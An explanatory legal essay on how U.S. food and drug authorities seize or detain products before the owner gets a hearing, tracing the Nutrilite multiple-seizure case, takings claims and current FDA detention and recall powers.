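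The growers said they had never used heptachlor. They hired a chemist and the pesticide's inventor to test the spinach, and neither found any heptachlor. They presented their evidence at an FDA hearing in Denver on 30 August, and the agency then retested a sample with a more sensitive method. On 24 September it admitted its original finding was wrong. By the end of the season the growers had plowed under 335 acres of good spinach that they couldn't sell.

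The growers had no hope of recovering under the Tort Claims Act because it excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. Courts had already applied that exclusion to careless statements as well as lies, including in a case where federal agents told a farmer that his healthy cattle were diseased. The growers therefore went to Congress. The Justice Department and the FDA's parent department opposed them, but in October 1964 Congress passed a private law (a statute for named people) allowing them to sue.

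The Court of Claims read this law as an admission that the government was liable. It decided only which losses the FDA had caused and how large they were. In July 1969, almost seven years after the seizure, it awarded the growers $301,974.33 of the $543,879.96 they had claimed.

Most of the award, about $227,000, was for spinach the growers had plowed under, and about $54,000 more was for sales at reduced prices. The condemned spinach, including storage and icing, came to $1,591.30, about half of 1 percent of the award. If the growers had recovered only the seized goods or their value, they would have borne nearly the whole loss. Their broker, who lost $5,437.06 on spinach he could not sell, received nothing.

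Unlike the Chilean growers, the spinach growers had a written admission of error from the FDA, but they still needed a special act of Congress to recover. Congress can refuse to pass such an act, so this remedy can't replace the right to a later hearing that the Supreme Court described in 1908.

### Compensation under the Takings Clause

Owners can also invoke the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The clause also applies to states and cities, and an owner does not have to prove carelessness. It may seem a good substitute for the lost damages suit, because the public benefits from quick seizures and so should pay for the mistakes.

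But the clause has exceptions that come from the same old cases as summary seizure, including one for nuisances. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas did not have to compensate a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when the state banned brewing. Owners have no right to use property in a way that harms the public, so the state takes nothing when it stops them. The owner of rotten poultry therefore gets no compensation, and few people think he should.

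The owner of good poultry has a better argument, because his property was never a nuisance. Courts have sometimes accepted that argument. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld compensation for turkey breeders whose healthy flock lost its market under a federal quarantine for bird flu. Other courts hold that no action to protect public safety is a taking. In 2019, a federal appeals court in Denver relied on that rule to deny payment to a Colorado family whose house the police had wrecked while trying to catch an armed shoplifter.

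The other exception is for necessity. The usual example is a city that blows up a house to stop a fire from spreading. The house is not a nuisance and its owner has done nothing wrong, but under the traditional rule he gets no compensation.

In 2020 an armed fugitive hid with a kidnapped teenager in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He let the girl go but refused to come out, and the police used tear gas and explosives to get in. The city refused to pay for the damage, so Baker sued, and a jury put her losses at about $60,000. The trial judge held that the city had taken her property.

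In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reversed Baker's award under the Takings Clause of the U.S. Constitution. It held that the city owed her nothing under the clause because, in an active emergency, officers had needed to damage the house to prevent imminent harm to people, but it declined to adopt the city's broader argument that the clause does not cover police actions. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2024, although Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the question was important and unsettled. In 2025 the trial court awarded Baker the money under the Texas constitution.

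The Fifth Circuit's test could help the owner of frozen poultry. Peckham let lawmakers decide whether unfit food was urgent enough to skip the hearing, but a court that applies the *Baker* rule has to look at the particular emergency. Forty-seven barrels in a locked freezer probably would not qualify. A city might then be allowed to destroy the poultry without a hearing but have to pay for it if it was good, which is close to what Holmes suggested in 1891.

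But the clause covers only property that the government takes or destroys, so owners could rarely use it to recover business lost when customers stop ordering. An owner who brings a takings claim against the United States must also normally accept that the officials acted lawfully, which is awkward when the owner's whole complaint is that they made a mistake.

### Does the 1908 reasoning survive without the lawsuit?

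There is a strong argument that courts should not rely on the 1908 decision if a modern inspector never has to prove to a jury that the food was unfit, because the decision depended on that requirement. Removing it also gives inspectors less reason to be careful. Fear of liability might have kept Holmes's inspectors from acting, but inspectors may act too readily if neither they nor their agency is liable for mistakes.

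The reply is that due process guarantees a hearing, and money is only one possible result. A libel action gives the owner a hearing before anyone destroys the goods, and he gets them back if he wins. He can ask a judge to set aside other federal orders, because Congress has waived the government's immunity from suits that do not seek money. On this view, Peckham relied on a damages suit because Chicago's ordinance offered no other hearing, and a government that provides a prompt hearing does not need to allow a damages suit as well. Defenders can add Stapleton's point that the threat of huge damages might make officials wait too long.

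The reply works well for goods that keep, such as canned food or capsules in a warehouse, if a judge hears the case soon. It is much weaker for fresh food. The import ban on Chilean fruit lasted only four days, so a court could hardly have heard 2,400 growers before it ended. A later ruling in their favor would not have restored a spoiled crop. The damages suit mattered most when officials had destroyed the property, because no judge could order its return. An official who burns the goods today under a law that provides neither a prior hearing nor compensation can't rely on the reply at all. The 1908 decision also supports him much less than its usual one-line summary suggests.

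## Why could the government seize a harmless vitamin product eleven times?

In the 1950 case, federal officials objected only to the vitamin product's sales booklet, whereas Chicago's inspectors had said the poultry itself was rotten. The U.S. Supreme Court still let the officials seize the product in several places at once, because Congress had authorized it. The Court also held that the officials' finding could not be reviewed separately from the seizure cases.

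### The booklet

Nutrilite Food Supplement combined mineral tablets with capsules of concentrated alfalfa, watercress and parsley with added vitamins. Mytinger & Casselberry, of Long Beach, California, distributed it nationally through more than 5,000 direct sellers, who used a booklet called *How to Get Well and Stay Well* in about 40 percent of first sales. The package label complied with the law, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Mytinger & Casselberry v. Ewing* (1949), but the law also treated a booklet that accompanied a product as part of its labelling.

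A version of the booklet in use in 1947 claimed that Nutrilite had "cured or greatly helped" several dozen conditions, including asthma, deafness, ulcers, "worry over small things", and both high and low blood pressure. In July 1947 the FDA held a hearing to consider criminal charges, and the company's lawyer promised to revise the booklet. The new 58-page edition appeared in January 1948. It no longer claimed cures directly, but it included case histories of people whom Nutrilite had supposedly relieved of diabetes, "feeblemindedness", stomach pains, sneezing and weeping.

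FDA agents then began questioning distributors and customers. The company asked the agency's Los Angeles office whether it objected to anything in the booklet, and the head of the office replied that the questions were routine. The company learned of an objection only on 11 October 1948, when it received the court papers from the first seizure. The objection was to pages 37 to 58, which contained the case histories. That day the company telegraphed its main agents to have those pages cut out "with sharp knife" and sealed. The next day its lawyer wrote to the FDA, asking officials to tell him if they objected to anything else.

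The FDA did not answer the letter, and a week later it had more Nutrilite seized in New York. In December it decided that the 36 remaining pages were misleading as well, although its officials had received them in September and had not objected. A week later it decided the same about a 42-page edition, which contained the 36 pages, slightly changed, and six new ones.

### How the law allowed several seizures

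Section 304(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act normally allowed the government only one libel action at a time over the same alleged misbranding. The owner could fight that case while selling the rest of its stock. The limit did not apply to adulterated goods, such as contaminated food, which the government could seize wherever it found them.

The limit on misbranding suits had two exceptions. The government could bring several suits if it had already won a case over the same misbranding. It could also do so if the head of the Federal Security Agency, which then included the FDA, had probable cause to believe that the product was dangerous to health, that its labelling was fraudulent, or that the labelling was materially misleading "to the injury or damage of the purchaser or consumer". Officials used the last ground against Nutrilite.

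An agency official could make this finding without hearing the owner. The agency then recommended seizures to the Attorney General, and if he agreed, the government filed a separate libel action in each district where it wanted to seize goods.

The owner could have the cases combined for a single jury trial in any district where one of the suits was already pending. To hold the trial elsewhere, it needed the government's agreement or a court order naming a district reasonably close to its main place of business. The government had not seized any Nutrilite in California, so the company could not choose Los Angeles on its own, though it could have defended itself most easily there.

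For the government to make more than one seizure, the official needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the labelling was misleading in a way that harmed buyers. He did not have to show that anyone had been hurt, or that waiting for the first trial would be dangerous. After a single seizure, the owner could have stayed in business while a court decided the test case. Congress intended multiple seizures to let the government stop sales before any court had decided whether the booklet was lawful.

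### From the first seizure to the Supreme Court

The dates below come mainly from the trial court's findings and the FDA's *Suit for injunction to restrain prosecution of pending seizures*, the agency's official notice of how the case ended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September 1948 | A secret indictment in Los Angeles charges Lee Mytinger and William Casselberry with misbranding, over the older edition of the booklet |
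| 28 and 30 September | Associate Commissioner Charles Crawford of the FDA approves one seizure, then several, over the 58-page edition |
| 6 October | First seizure, in Belleville, New Jersey |
| 19 and 28 October | Seizures in New York City and Buffalo |
| 1 December | Seizure in Hastings, Nebraska |
| 2 December | Assistant Commissioner George Larrick finds the 36-page edition misleading |
| 9 December | Commissioner Paul Dunbar finds the 42-page edition misleading |
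| 15 December to 4 January 1949 | Seizures in Belleville again, Spokane, Seattle, Clarkfield (Minnesota), Chicago and St. Petersburg |
| 30 December 1948 | The company sues the officials in Washington, D.C. |
| 24 or 26 January 1949 | Judge David Pine rules that the wrong officials made the findings |
| 28 January | The agency's acting head, J. Donald Kingsley, makes three new findings |
| 4 March | Pine dismisses the complaint, and the company files another that attacks the statute itself |
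| 7 March | Judge Edward Tamm temporarily bars new seizures |
| 6 April | A three-judge court suspends all the libel actions except the first |
| 16 May | The Supreme Court refuses the government's request to stop the trial |
| 17 to 27 October | Trial before the three judges |
| 14 December | The three judges permanently bar the seizures |
| 29 May 1950 | The Supreme Court reverses their decision |
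| 21 July | Tamm dissolves the injunction |

The sources differ on the number of seizures. The Supreme Court counted eleven "between September and December, 1948", but the trial court's list has ten entries, dated from October to January, and the FDA's notice also refers to ten suits. The list's Chicago entry covers two days, so the eleventh seizure may have been a second one there.

The seizures, whether there were eleven or ten, continued after the company sued. Over the next five days, officials seized Nutrilite in Minnesota, Illinois and Florida.

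### Who had to make the finding?

The company won the first ruling on a question of delegation. Section 304(a) required "the Administrator" to have probable cause, based on facts that he or any agency employee had found. The Administrator was Oscar Ewing, head of the whole Federal Security Agency, but three FDA officials had made the decisions on Nutrilite. Judge Pine of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Ewing could not delegate this power to them. He also called their actions "unfair", "drastic", "shocking" and "harsh".

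Within days, Kingsley, standing in for Ewing, signed three new decisions with the same wording as the ones Pine had rejected. The company had twice asked him for a hearing before he signed them, and he had refused. He discussed Pine's ruling only with his own lawyer, Dunbar and Crawford, and he did not read all three editions of the booklet before condemning them.

Requiring a senior official to make the decision can protect an owner if that official looks at the case afresh. Kingsley apparently did not, and he signed only after all the seizures had taken place. The Supreme Court later described the findings of Crawford, Larrick and Dunbar as the basis for the seizures without mentioning Kingsley, so it never discussed whether a finding could authorize a seizure that had already happened.

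### What the trial judges found

The government argued that the three judges should not decide whether the booklet was misleading. It said that Congress had left the question of probable cause to the Administrator alone, and that any trial over the booklet belonged in the libel actions. The judges heard about ten days of evidence anyway and made 43 findings of fact, most of them very bad for the FDA.

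Crawford had approved the first seizure without reading the first 36 pages of the booklet. He, Larrick, Dunbar and Kingsley said they had relied on written findings by an FDA employee, Dr. Robert Butz. None of the officials who testified had discussed these findings with Butz. Butz had worked from excerpts of the 58-page edition and had not seen an analysis of what Nutrilite contained. He took back some of his findings in a deposition. The government did not call him as a witness, and the judges inferred that his testimony would have hurt its case.

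They also found that the FDA was trying to put pressure on the company through seizures. A. G. Murray, an FDA administrator, had written a memorandum about a plan to "keep the pressure" on it until a court stopped the seizures or the criminal case in California came to trial. Larrick admitted that the memorandum accurately stated the FDA's policy. To speed things up, the agency had copies of the booklet mimeographed for federal prosecutors. It made no effort to get an early trial in any of the libel actions.

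The seizures cost the company far more in lost sales than in lost goods. The government took Nutrilite worth $6,822.17, but the judges put the lost sales at about $100,000 a month. Some distributors resigned, and others were frightened and worked less. State and local health officials had also blocked sales in several places at the FDA's request, before the government sued there. The officials admitted that no law would let them compensate the company if it won.

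In November 1948 the company asked for the three pending cases to be tried together in Los Angeles. The government offered only Phoenix or San Francisco, and would not promise to hold off further seizures in return. In September 1949 government lawyers told a court in New Jersey that they did not want the cases tried in Los Angeles. Three days later the government filed its own suit in Los Angeles over the same booklet. The judges concluded that it had done this deliberately to increase the harm to the company.

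Finally, the judges found no emergency. Nutrilite had been on sale since about 1933, and the FDA had known about it since 1939. The officials had received no complaints from buyers, and the agency's own survey suggested that customers did not think they were buying a cure for a disease. The judges therefore held that the booklet was not misleading, that the part of section 304(a) used against Nutrilite was unconstitutional, and that the officials had acted arbitrarily.

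The evidence of harassment seems strong, because much of it came from the FDA's own memorandum and admissions. The finding that the booklet misled nobody is harder to accept. The 58-page edition had a promise of recovery in its title and a case history about diabetes inside. Some readers could reasonably have taken it as medical advice, even if the surveyed users did not. The FDA may well have had a decent case and pursued it abusively.

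### Justice Douglas's argument

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the trial court by six votes to two, in an opinion by Justice William O. Douglas. Justice Tom Clark took no part. He had been Attorney General when the seizures began, and the company had originally named him as a defendant. The Court held that the company had no constitutional right to a hearing before the agency made its finding, and that the trial court had no power to review the finding.

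Douglas mainly argued that the probable-cause finding "has no effect in and of itself". It allowed the government to bring several suits, but the Attorney General still had to decide whether to sue. If he did, the owner would get a full hearing in court.

This describes the procedure correctly, but the finding removed the owner's protection against several suits at once, and losing that protection could put a company out of business before the trial. The Attorney General was a check only if he sometimes refused. The FDA apparently did not expect many refusals, since it was preparing copies of the booklet in bulk for prosecutors.

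Douglas also relied on earlier cases that, in his summary, allowed an agency to make a preliminary decision without a hearing if the owner got one "before the final administrative order becomes effective". He said that the Nutrilite case did not go as far as those cases, because the agency was only deciding whether to recommend a lawsuit. That is true of the agency's role, but the Nutrilite seizures took effect before any hearing.

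Douglas accepted that several seizures could do a business irreparable harm, but he replied that a criminal charge can be just as harmful. A grand jury can indict a man without hearing him, and officers can then arrest him and hold him for trial. If the Constitution allows this when someone's liberty is at stake, it is hard to see why a company should get a hearing before the government sues to seize its vitamins.

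This is a good argument against requiring a full hearing before every lawsuit, but a less convincing defense of what happened to Nutrilite. Grand jurors are citizens who can refuse to indict, whereas the officials who made these findings worked for the agency that wanted the seizures. Prosecutors can also file some charges without a grand jury, but in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) the Supreme Court held that a person arrested on a prosecutor's charge alone must promptly get a judge's decision on probable cause before the state can detain him for long. Since then, Douglas's comparison has supported a quick check by a judge at least as well as no check.

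An indictment also normally leads to one trial. The company was willing to defend the first libel action and objected only to the others.

Douglas wrote that where "only property rights are concerned", it is enough for the owner to get a hearing and a court decision "at some stage", even if the seizure comes first. He cited a case about collecting taxes and two about wartime controls on rents and prices. All three supported his rule, but in each the government could point to an unusual need for speed. The trial judges had found no such need in Nutrilite's case.

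The rule also assumes that a later hearing can repair most of the harm. It probably could for the seized capsules, which were worth less than $7,000. But a court could not bring back customers who had read about the seizures in the newspaper, and the government had admitted that it would not pay for that lost business. Later decisions have made this assumption the weakest part of the opinion as a general statement of law. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), for example, the Court required a hearing before seizure even though the property was ordinary household goods.

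**Congress can protect people from harmless goods with misleading labels.** Douglas called destroying property to protect public health one of the oldest examples of acting without a hearing. He saw no constitutional reason Congress could not extend this power to protect consumers from harmless products sold "as panaceas for man's ills". He added that "for all we know" misleading labels did the most damage, and that this was for Congress to decide.

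A false claim about a harmless pill can be as dangerous as a bad pill. Someone with diabetes who believes that alfalfa capsules will help might put off seeing a doctor, and could die as a result. The false claim may also reach many more people than a barrel of spoiled poultry.

However, Douglas did not say that this had happened or was likely to happen with Nutrilite, because he left that judgment entirely to Congress. Justice Peckham had also deferred to lawmakers in 1908, but the danger in his case was fairly obvious, since people who eat rotten chicken can get sick the same day. Douglas deferred to Congress without requiring an obvious or immediate danger. Under this part of his argument alone, Congress could skip the hearing before a seizure for almost any product with a misleading label. The real limit came from elsewhere in the statute, which required the government to go to court and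 not destroy the goods until the case was over.

**Courts may not review the finding separately.** Douglas gave several reasons why the trial court should not have heard the case. The finding had no binding legal effect. Congress had expressly allowed owners to challenge some other decisions under the act in court, such as a refusal to approve a new drug, but not this one. Above all, separate review would defeat the purpose of the law. A court that could stop the seizures of Nutrilite until it had heard the case could also stop seizures of a product that was poisoning people.

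The last reason is probably the best one in the opinion, and the case illustrates it. Court orders blocked new seizures of Nutrilite for more than sixteen months, from March 1949 until July 1950. A seller of a dangerous product would gladly accept that much delay. Douglas thought the single trial already gave the owner a suitable remedy, and that Congress had weighed the "temporary interference" with a seller's business against the possible harm to the public.

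But he reasoned as if the only options were to let any court halt all seizures or to have no separate review at all. A court could, for instance, have quickly heard a claim of bad faith while the existing seizures stayed in place. A single trial also avoids the expense of fighting in ten courts but doesn't prevent the company from losing sales while it waits.

### Were the suits meant to do harm?

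Justice Robert Jackson thought the majority should have asked whether officials had misused the statute, even assuming the statute was valid. The trial court had found that officials started many suits in distant places to harass the company and its dealers, and that they meant to damage the business before a court could try the issues. Jackson pointed out that the majority did not "criticize or reverse" any of the 43 findings, which rested largely on undisputed evidence and on the government's own sources.

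Jackson also noted that the government had once asked the Court for protection from the same problem. In the 1930s, utility holding companies filed many suits against a new federal law, and the government wanted most of them to wait for a test case. The Court agreed in *Landis v. North American Co.* (1936) that judges can pause such suits. Jackson thought the injury there was less apparent than that to Mytinger & Casselberry. Douglas also cited *Landis*, but as evidence that Congress had already given owners equivalent protection by letting them combine their cases.

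Jackson called the company's argument "not frivolous, to say the least", though he did not claim that the company should win, and said he could not join a decision that passed over the argument in silence. That criticism seems fair. Douglas wrote that any official's discretion "may be abused" and that due process does not require a court to review that discretion before the official acts. This explains why a company can't demand a hearing in advance merely because officials might abuse their power, but not what a court should do when it has already held a trial and found that they did.

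Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted nearly everything in Douglas's opinion. He agreed that Congress could give an agency unreviewable discretion to start many suits, even against a harmless product sold with false claims, and that it had done so here. He dissented because he could not answer Jackson's argument. Frankfurter thought an owner should still be able to go to court to prove that an agency had gone beyond "the broadest bounds of fair discretion", even if such claims would be rare and usually fail.

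Under Frankfurter's position, the government could still act almost as quickly, since an owner could not get a trial merely by disagreeing with the finding. But an owner can easily allege bad faith, and disproving it takes time. The trial court needed a 1,500-page record to decide the question, and it barred new seizures while it did so. If every distributor could get a trial and a pause in seizures by accusing the FDA of harassment, such delays might become routine.

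A court could manage this by requiring strong evidence at the start. The Murray memorandum would probably have met that standard, and few other owners would have similar evidence. The majority did not consider this possibility, so *Ewing* is a clearer authority on ordinary seizures than on seizures that officials make for an improper purpose.

### What became of the Nutrilite cases

Douglas had promised the company "a full hearing before the court" in the libel actions, but the company never had a hearing on whether its booklet was misleading.

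After the reversal, the company again tried to get the cases moved to Los Angeles. They were still in their early stages on 30 October 1950, two years after the first seizure, when Chief Judge Fake was considering how to combine "some ten libel actions", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *United States v. 91 Packages* (1950). The FDA's *Alleged misbranding of Nutrilite Food Supplement* records that the company lost its request to move them to Southern California and that they went to the Northern District of California instead. They ended in consent decrees (court orders agreed to by both sides), which sent the seized Nutrilite to charities.

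The government's separate suit in Southern California also ended in a consent decree. The FDA's *Action to enjoin and restrain interstate shipment of Nutrilite Food Supplement* (1951) lists it as an injunction against the distributor, the manufacturer and the men who ran them. The only court to hold a trial about the booklet had found it lawful, but the Supreme Court had reversed that court's decision.

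The company was partly responsible for the delay. Its own lawsuit had put most of the libel actions on hold, and it could have insisted on a trial at the end instead of settling. Still, the case shows that a right to a hearing doesn't guarantee a decision, since the company had that right from October 1948 and the cases ended without anyone using it.

The business survived. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, later brought its own case against the company. The complaint put the company's 1956 sales at about $26 million, and the FTC's *Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc., et al* (1960) reports that the company had 80,700 distributors by the end of 1958. We can't tell from this whether the trial judges exaggerated when they said that more seizures would destroy the business, because the courts had blocked the FDA's planned seizures for over a year.

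The company used the consent decree in its marketing, and in 1960 the FTC ordered it to stop representing the decree as an endorsement of Nutrilite by the U.S. government, the court and the FDA. This makes the FDA's distrust of the company's sales methods look less unreasonable, though it does not prove that the 1948 booklet was misleading.

### When a company can sue the FDA first

In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court held that *Ewing* did not always prevent people from challenging the FDA in court before it enforced the law against them. Otherwise, companies would often have had to break a rule to find out whether it was valid. The FDA had issued a regulation requiring drug companies to print a drug's generic name every time they used its brand name in labelling or advertising. The companies said that Congress had not given the agency the power to require this,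 and they sued before it had enforced the regulation against anyone.

The government relied on *Ewing*. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, replied that the Nutrilite distributor had tried to interrupt the early stages of a factual decision about one product, which would have prevented the normal seizure process from working. The drug companies, by contrast, were challenging a final regulation on a purely legal ground. The regulation affected them immediately because they had to either reprint their labels and advertisements at considerable expense or risk prosecution. Harlan held that a court could hear such a case if the legal question was ready to decide and waiting would cause real hardship.

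The distinction is sensible, but *Abbott* also undermined some of Douglas's reasoning. Douglas had been unwilling "easily to infer" that Congress wanted courts to review the finding, whereas Harlan presumed that people can challenge an agency's final action in court unless there is clear evidence that Congress meant to prevent it. Douglas had also inferred that Congress meant to exclude review of the finding because it had expressly provided for review of other decisions. Harlan thought this kind of inference was too weak to bar review. Douglas's other reasons survived, particularly that the finding was preliminary and that the owner could make its case in the seizure suit.

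Federal appeals courts have continued to apply *Ewing* to seizures. In *Parke, Davis & Co. v. Califano* (1977), the Sixth Circuit overturned an order that had stopped the FDA from seizing more of a company's product. In *Pharmadyne Laboratories v. Kennedy* (1979), the Third Circuit also sided with the agency against a drug company that wanted a court to block seizures. Each company could raise its objections when it defended the goods, so the courts saw no reason to allow a separate lawsuit.

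As a result, a company's chance of getting to court early depends partly on how the FDA acts. The company can often challenge a general rule before losing any sales. But if the agency seizes the company's products, the company usually has to wait for the seizure cases, even though it may need a court's help more urgently.

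## How do food and drug authorities stop a product before a hearing today?

The federal government can still seize a product in several places before the owner gets a hearing, as it did with Nutrilite. Since then, Congress has also let the FDA act without going to court. The agency can detain goods for up to 30 days, order a company to recall food, and stop all sales from a food factory by suspending its registration.

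The table below sets out these powers as they stand in *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes. Formally, most of them belong to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA. "Unlawful" here means misbranded or adulterated. Adulterated goods include contaminated food and food kept in filthy conditions.

| Power | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | When the hearing comes | Who then goes to court |
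|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court seizure, § 334(a) | The FDA and the Justice Department, with a warrant from a court | A complaint alleging that the goods are unlawful | Until the case ends | After the seizure, in court | The government, normally before the seizure |
| Detention of drugs, devices and tobacco, § 334(g) | An FDA inspector, with a designated official's approval | Reason to believe the goods are unlawful | 20 days, or 30 if the FDA needs longer to sue | Within 5 days of an appeal | The government, if it wants to keep holding the goods |
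| Detention of food, § 334(h) | An FDA officer, with approval from a district director or someone more senior | Reason to believe the food is unlawful | 20 days, or 30 if the FDA needs longer to sue | Within 5 days of an appeal | The government, or the owner if the FDA confirms the order |
| Mandatory food recall, § 350l | Only the FDA commissioner can order the recall itself | Reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or breaks allergen-labelling rules, and will cause serious harm or death | No fixed limit | Within 2 days of an order to stop distribution | The company, if it wants a court to overturn the order |
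| Suspension of a food facility's registration, § 350d | The FDA commissioner | Reasonable probability that the facility's food will cause serious harm or death | Until the FDA lifts it | Within 2 business days, unless both sides agree otherwise | The company, if it wants a court to overturn the order |

### From inspection to seizure

Before a seizure, FDA staff build a case internally. Under the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, the investigators, scientists and lawyers involved must each approve their part of the case, and a committee settles disagreements. Staff normally have 10 working days after an inspection or laboratory result to write up the case and another 13 to send it to the Justice Department, with less time in an emergency. The evidence should generally be no more than 60 days old when it reaches the U.S. Attorney, the federal prosecutor for the district.

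The decision is still ex parte, because the owner takes no part in these discussions. But the FDA now asks more of its staff than it did in 1948, when an official approved the first Nutrilite seizure without reading the booklet's first 36 pages.

The U.S. Attorney then files a complaint in the federal court for the place where the goods are. This is the modern form of the libel action, so the goods themselves are the defendant. The court issues a warrant for their "arrest", and a U.S. marshal takes them away or leaves them in place under the court's control.

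If the owner does nothing, the government wins by default, and the marshal destroys the goods, sells them or gives them to charity. An owner who wants them back must file a claim. He can then agree to a consent decree, in which he admits the violation, pays the costs and tries to clean, relabel or otherwise fix the goods under FDA supervision. He must first post a bond of about twice their retail value, since a smaller bond might let him profit from selling them unfixed.

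The owner can instead contest the case, and either side can ask for a jury. Some trials start more than three years after shipment, so the FDA tells its staff to preserve shipping records. An owner who loses must also pay court costs and storage. The delay and these costs may give an owner good reason to settle even if he thinks the FDA is wrong.

Current law deals with one of the Chicago storage company's complaints, that destroying the goods would destroy the evidence. Before trial, the court must let the owner take a sample of the seized goods and get a copy of the government's laboratory analysis. With some exceptions, the FDA must also give the owner part of its own sample on request.

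A seizure in Missouri in late 2025 of products containing concentrated 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) followed this sequence. 7-OH is a compound from the kratom plant that acts on the brain's opioid receptors. The FDA warned two firms in the Kansas City area that such products were illegal, and its inspectors later found the firms still distributing them, according to the Justice Department. The government filed complaints in the federal court for western Missouri, and marshals seized about 73,000 units worth roughly $1 million. The FDA said the units came from three firms, but the Justice Department named two.

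The FDA can also seek a "mass seizure" of the products at a site, for example when rats have infested a warehouse. It does not need to find filth on every lot, but it leaves out food that the infestation could not reach, such as canned goods or products in a freezer.

### Does a judge see the case before the goods are taken?

Authorities normally file a case in court before seizing a product, but a judge may not have examined the evidence, and the owner has not yet been heard. Food Safety News' *Feds Seize Food at Illinois Warehouse* (2011) describes how, in October 2011, marshals took peanuts, flour and rice from a warehouse in Streamwood, Illinois, under a warrant from the federal district court. Investigators had found live rodents and birds there.

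The seizure statute lets the government take a product "by process pursuant to the libel", which means the government files a complaint and gets a warrant based on it. The statute does not require a judge to find probable cause before the court issues the warrant. The federal court rules for these cases determine whether a judge or a court clerk signs it. A clerk would not normally weigh the evidence, and even a judge would see only the government's side.

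Going to court still provides some protection, though much less than a prior hearing would. The government has to make specific allegations in public, and the Justice Department has to agree to bring the case. The court also controls the goods from then on, so the FDA can't dispose of them by itself.

The FDA can seize counterfeit drugs and the equipment used to make them without going to court first, and file the complaint afterwards.

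### Can the government still make multiple seizures?

The rule that the Supreme Court considered in 1950 survives almost unchanged. It limits the government to one libel action at a time over the same misbranding, with the same two exceptions as in 1948. The Secretary of Health and Human Services now decides whether there is probable cause, still based on facts that any employee of the department may find "without hearing". The U.S. Code section, *Seizure*, was still in force in a copy checked in March 2026.

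So the FDA could probably still make multiple seizures of a harmless product over a misleading booklet, as it did with Nutrilite. The owner can have the cases combined for one trial but can't make the government prove its probable-cause finding before the seizures start. The FDA tells its staff to check the limit before planning multiple seizures, and to avoid seizures that would do little to correct the problem.

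The limit often does not matter because it covers only misbranding. The FDA considered the Missouri products adulterated, so the government could seize them wherever it found them.

The government can also sue the company for an injunction, a court order to stop breaking the law. This can prevent the company from selling another batch after marshals seize its existing stock. The Justice Department's *More Than Two Million Illicit Vaping Products Seized in Nationwide Sweep* describes injunction suits against the distributors and retailers whose illegal vaping products the marshals had seized.

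The government sometimes seeks an injunction instead. In August 2026, the Justice Department sued the maker of Darwin's Natural Pet Products over allegedly adulterated pet food (*Complaint for Permanent Injunction*, 2026). A company can normally respond before a court issues a permanent injunction, but the court can issue a temporary one sooner in an emergency.

### Holding goods for up to 30 days

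Detention lets the FDA keep goods where they are while it prepares a court case. Congress first allowed it for medical devices in 1976, then for food in 2002, tobacco in 2009 and drugs in 2012. The power to detain drugs took effect in 2014, after the FDA issued regulations.

In 2011, Congress made it much easier to detain food. An officer now needs only "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded, whereas the law previously required "credible evidence or information" that it threatened serious harm or death to people or animals. The FDA can therefore detain food that is safe to eat if it has reason to believe the label is unlawful. The Supreme Court had accepted in 1950 that the government may hold a harmless product through a court seizure before hearing its owner, and the 2011 change extended that principle to detention.

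The time limit reduces the harm an error can do, at least for food that keeps. After 20 days, or 30 at most, the FDA must release the goods unless it has gone to court. It used nearly all 30 days at a food warehouse in Zillah, Washington, where it detained goods on 2 September 2011 after finding signs of rodents and insects. According to Food Safety News' *Feds Seize Foods at Washington Warehouse* (2011), the government filed a complaint on 29 September, 27 days after the detention began, and marshals seized the food the next day.

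An owner who appeals is entitled to an informal hearing and a decision within five days. If the FDA misses that deadline for food, the detention order ends automatically. If the FDA confirms the order, the owner can ask a court to review it. The statute does not give owners of drugs, devices or tobacco the same automatic release.

The food procedure has a gap, though, because the owner's appeal within the agency ends as soon as the government files a seizure or injunction suit. The government could file on the fourth day and replace a decision due the next day with a court case that might last years. It would have a legitimate reason to file, since it must sue to keep holding the food, but the owner would lose his quickest chance to correct a mistake.

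State officials sometimes hold goods before a federal seizure, under an order called an embargo. Food Safety News' *Marshals Seize Food for Rodent and Insect Infestations* (2013) describes a case in Waynesboro, Virginia, where the state's agriculture department embargoed some of the goods before the seizure. The FDA asks for an embargo only when it is confident that it will approve a seizure.

### The first mandatory recall

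In the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, Congress gave the FDA the power to order recalls of food that has already left the factory. Under U.S. Code § 350l, the agency must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food immediately and to tell its customers to do the same. The agency must offer an informal hearing within two days, and the commissioner can order a recall only after the company has had that opportunity.

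The company therefore gets a later hearing on the order to stop distribution but a prior hearing on the recall. This makes sense because a recall is harder to undo. A company can resume shipments the next morning, but it can't recover products that its customers have thrown away.

The FDA issued its first mandatory recall order in 2018, against Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company that sold powdered kratom. Six samples associated with the company had tested positive for salmonella. According to the FDA, Triangle would not let investigators see its records, and its employees refused to discuss the findings.

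The FDA offered Triangle a voluntary recall on 30 March and ordered it to stop distribution on 31 March. Triangle did not respond in time to the offer of a hearing, and the FDA treated this as a waiver. The FDA ordered the recall on 2 April, according to CIFOR's *Important FDA Information* (2018).

Those four days ran from Good Friday to Easter Monday, so the company had only a holiday weekend to find a lawyer and ask for a hearing. The timing may not have mattered, because Triangle had already refused to cooperate. But a two-day deadline can hurt a company that wants to defend itself and needs time to test its own samples.

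The order covered all the company's food products containing powdered kratom, going back to April 2017. Triangle later listed 26 of them in its notice, *Triangle Pharmataturals Recalls Kratom Products Due to Potential Salmonella Contamination*. The FDA had not found salmonella in every product, but without the company's records it would have struggled to separate safe batches from contaminated ones.

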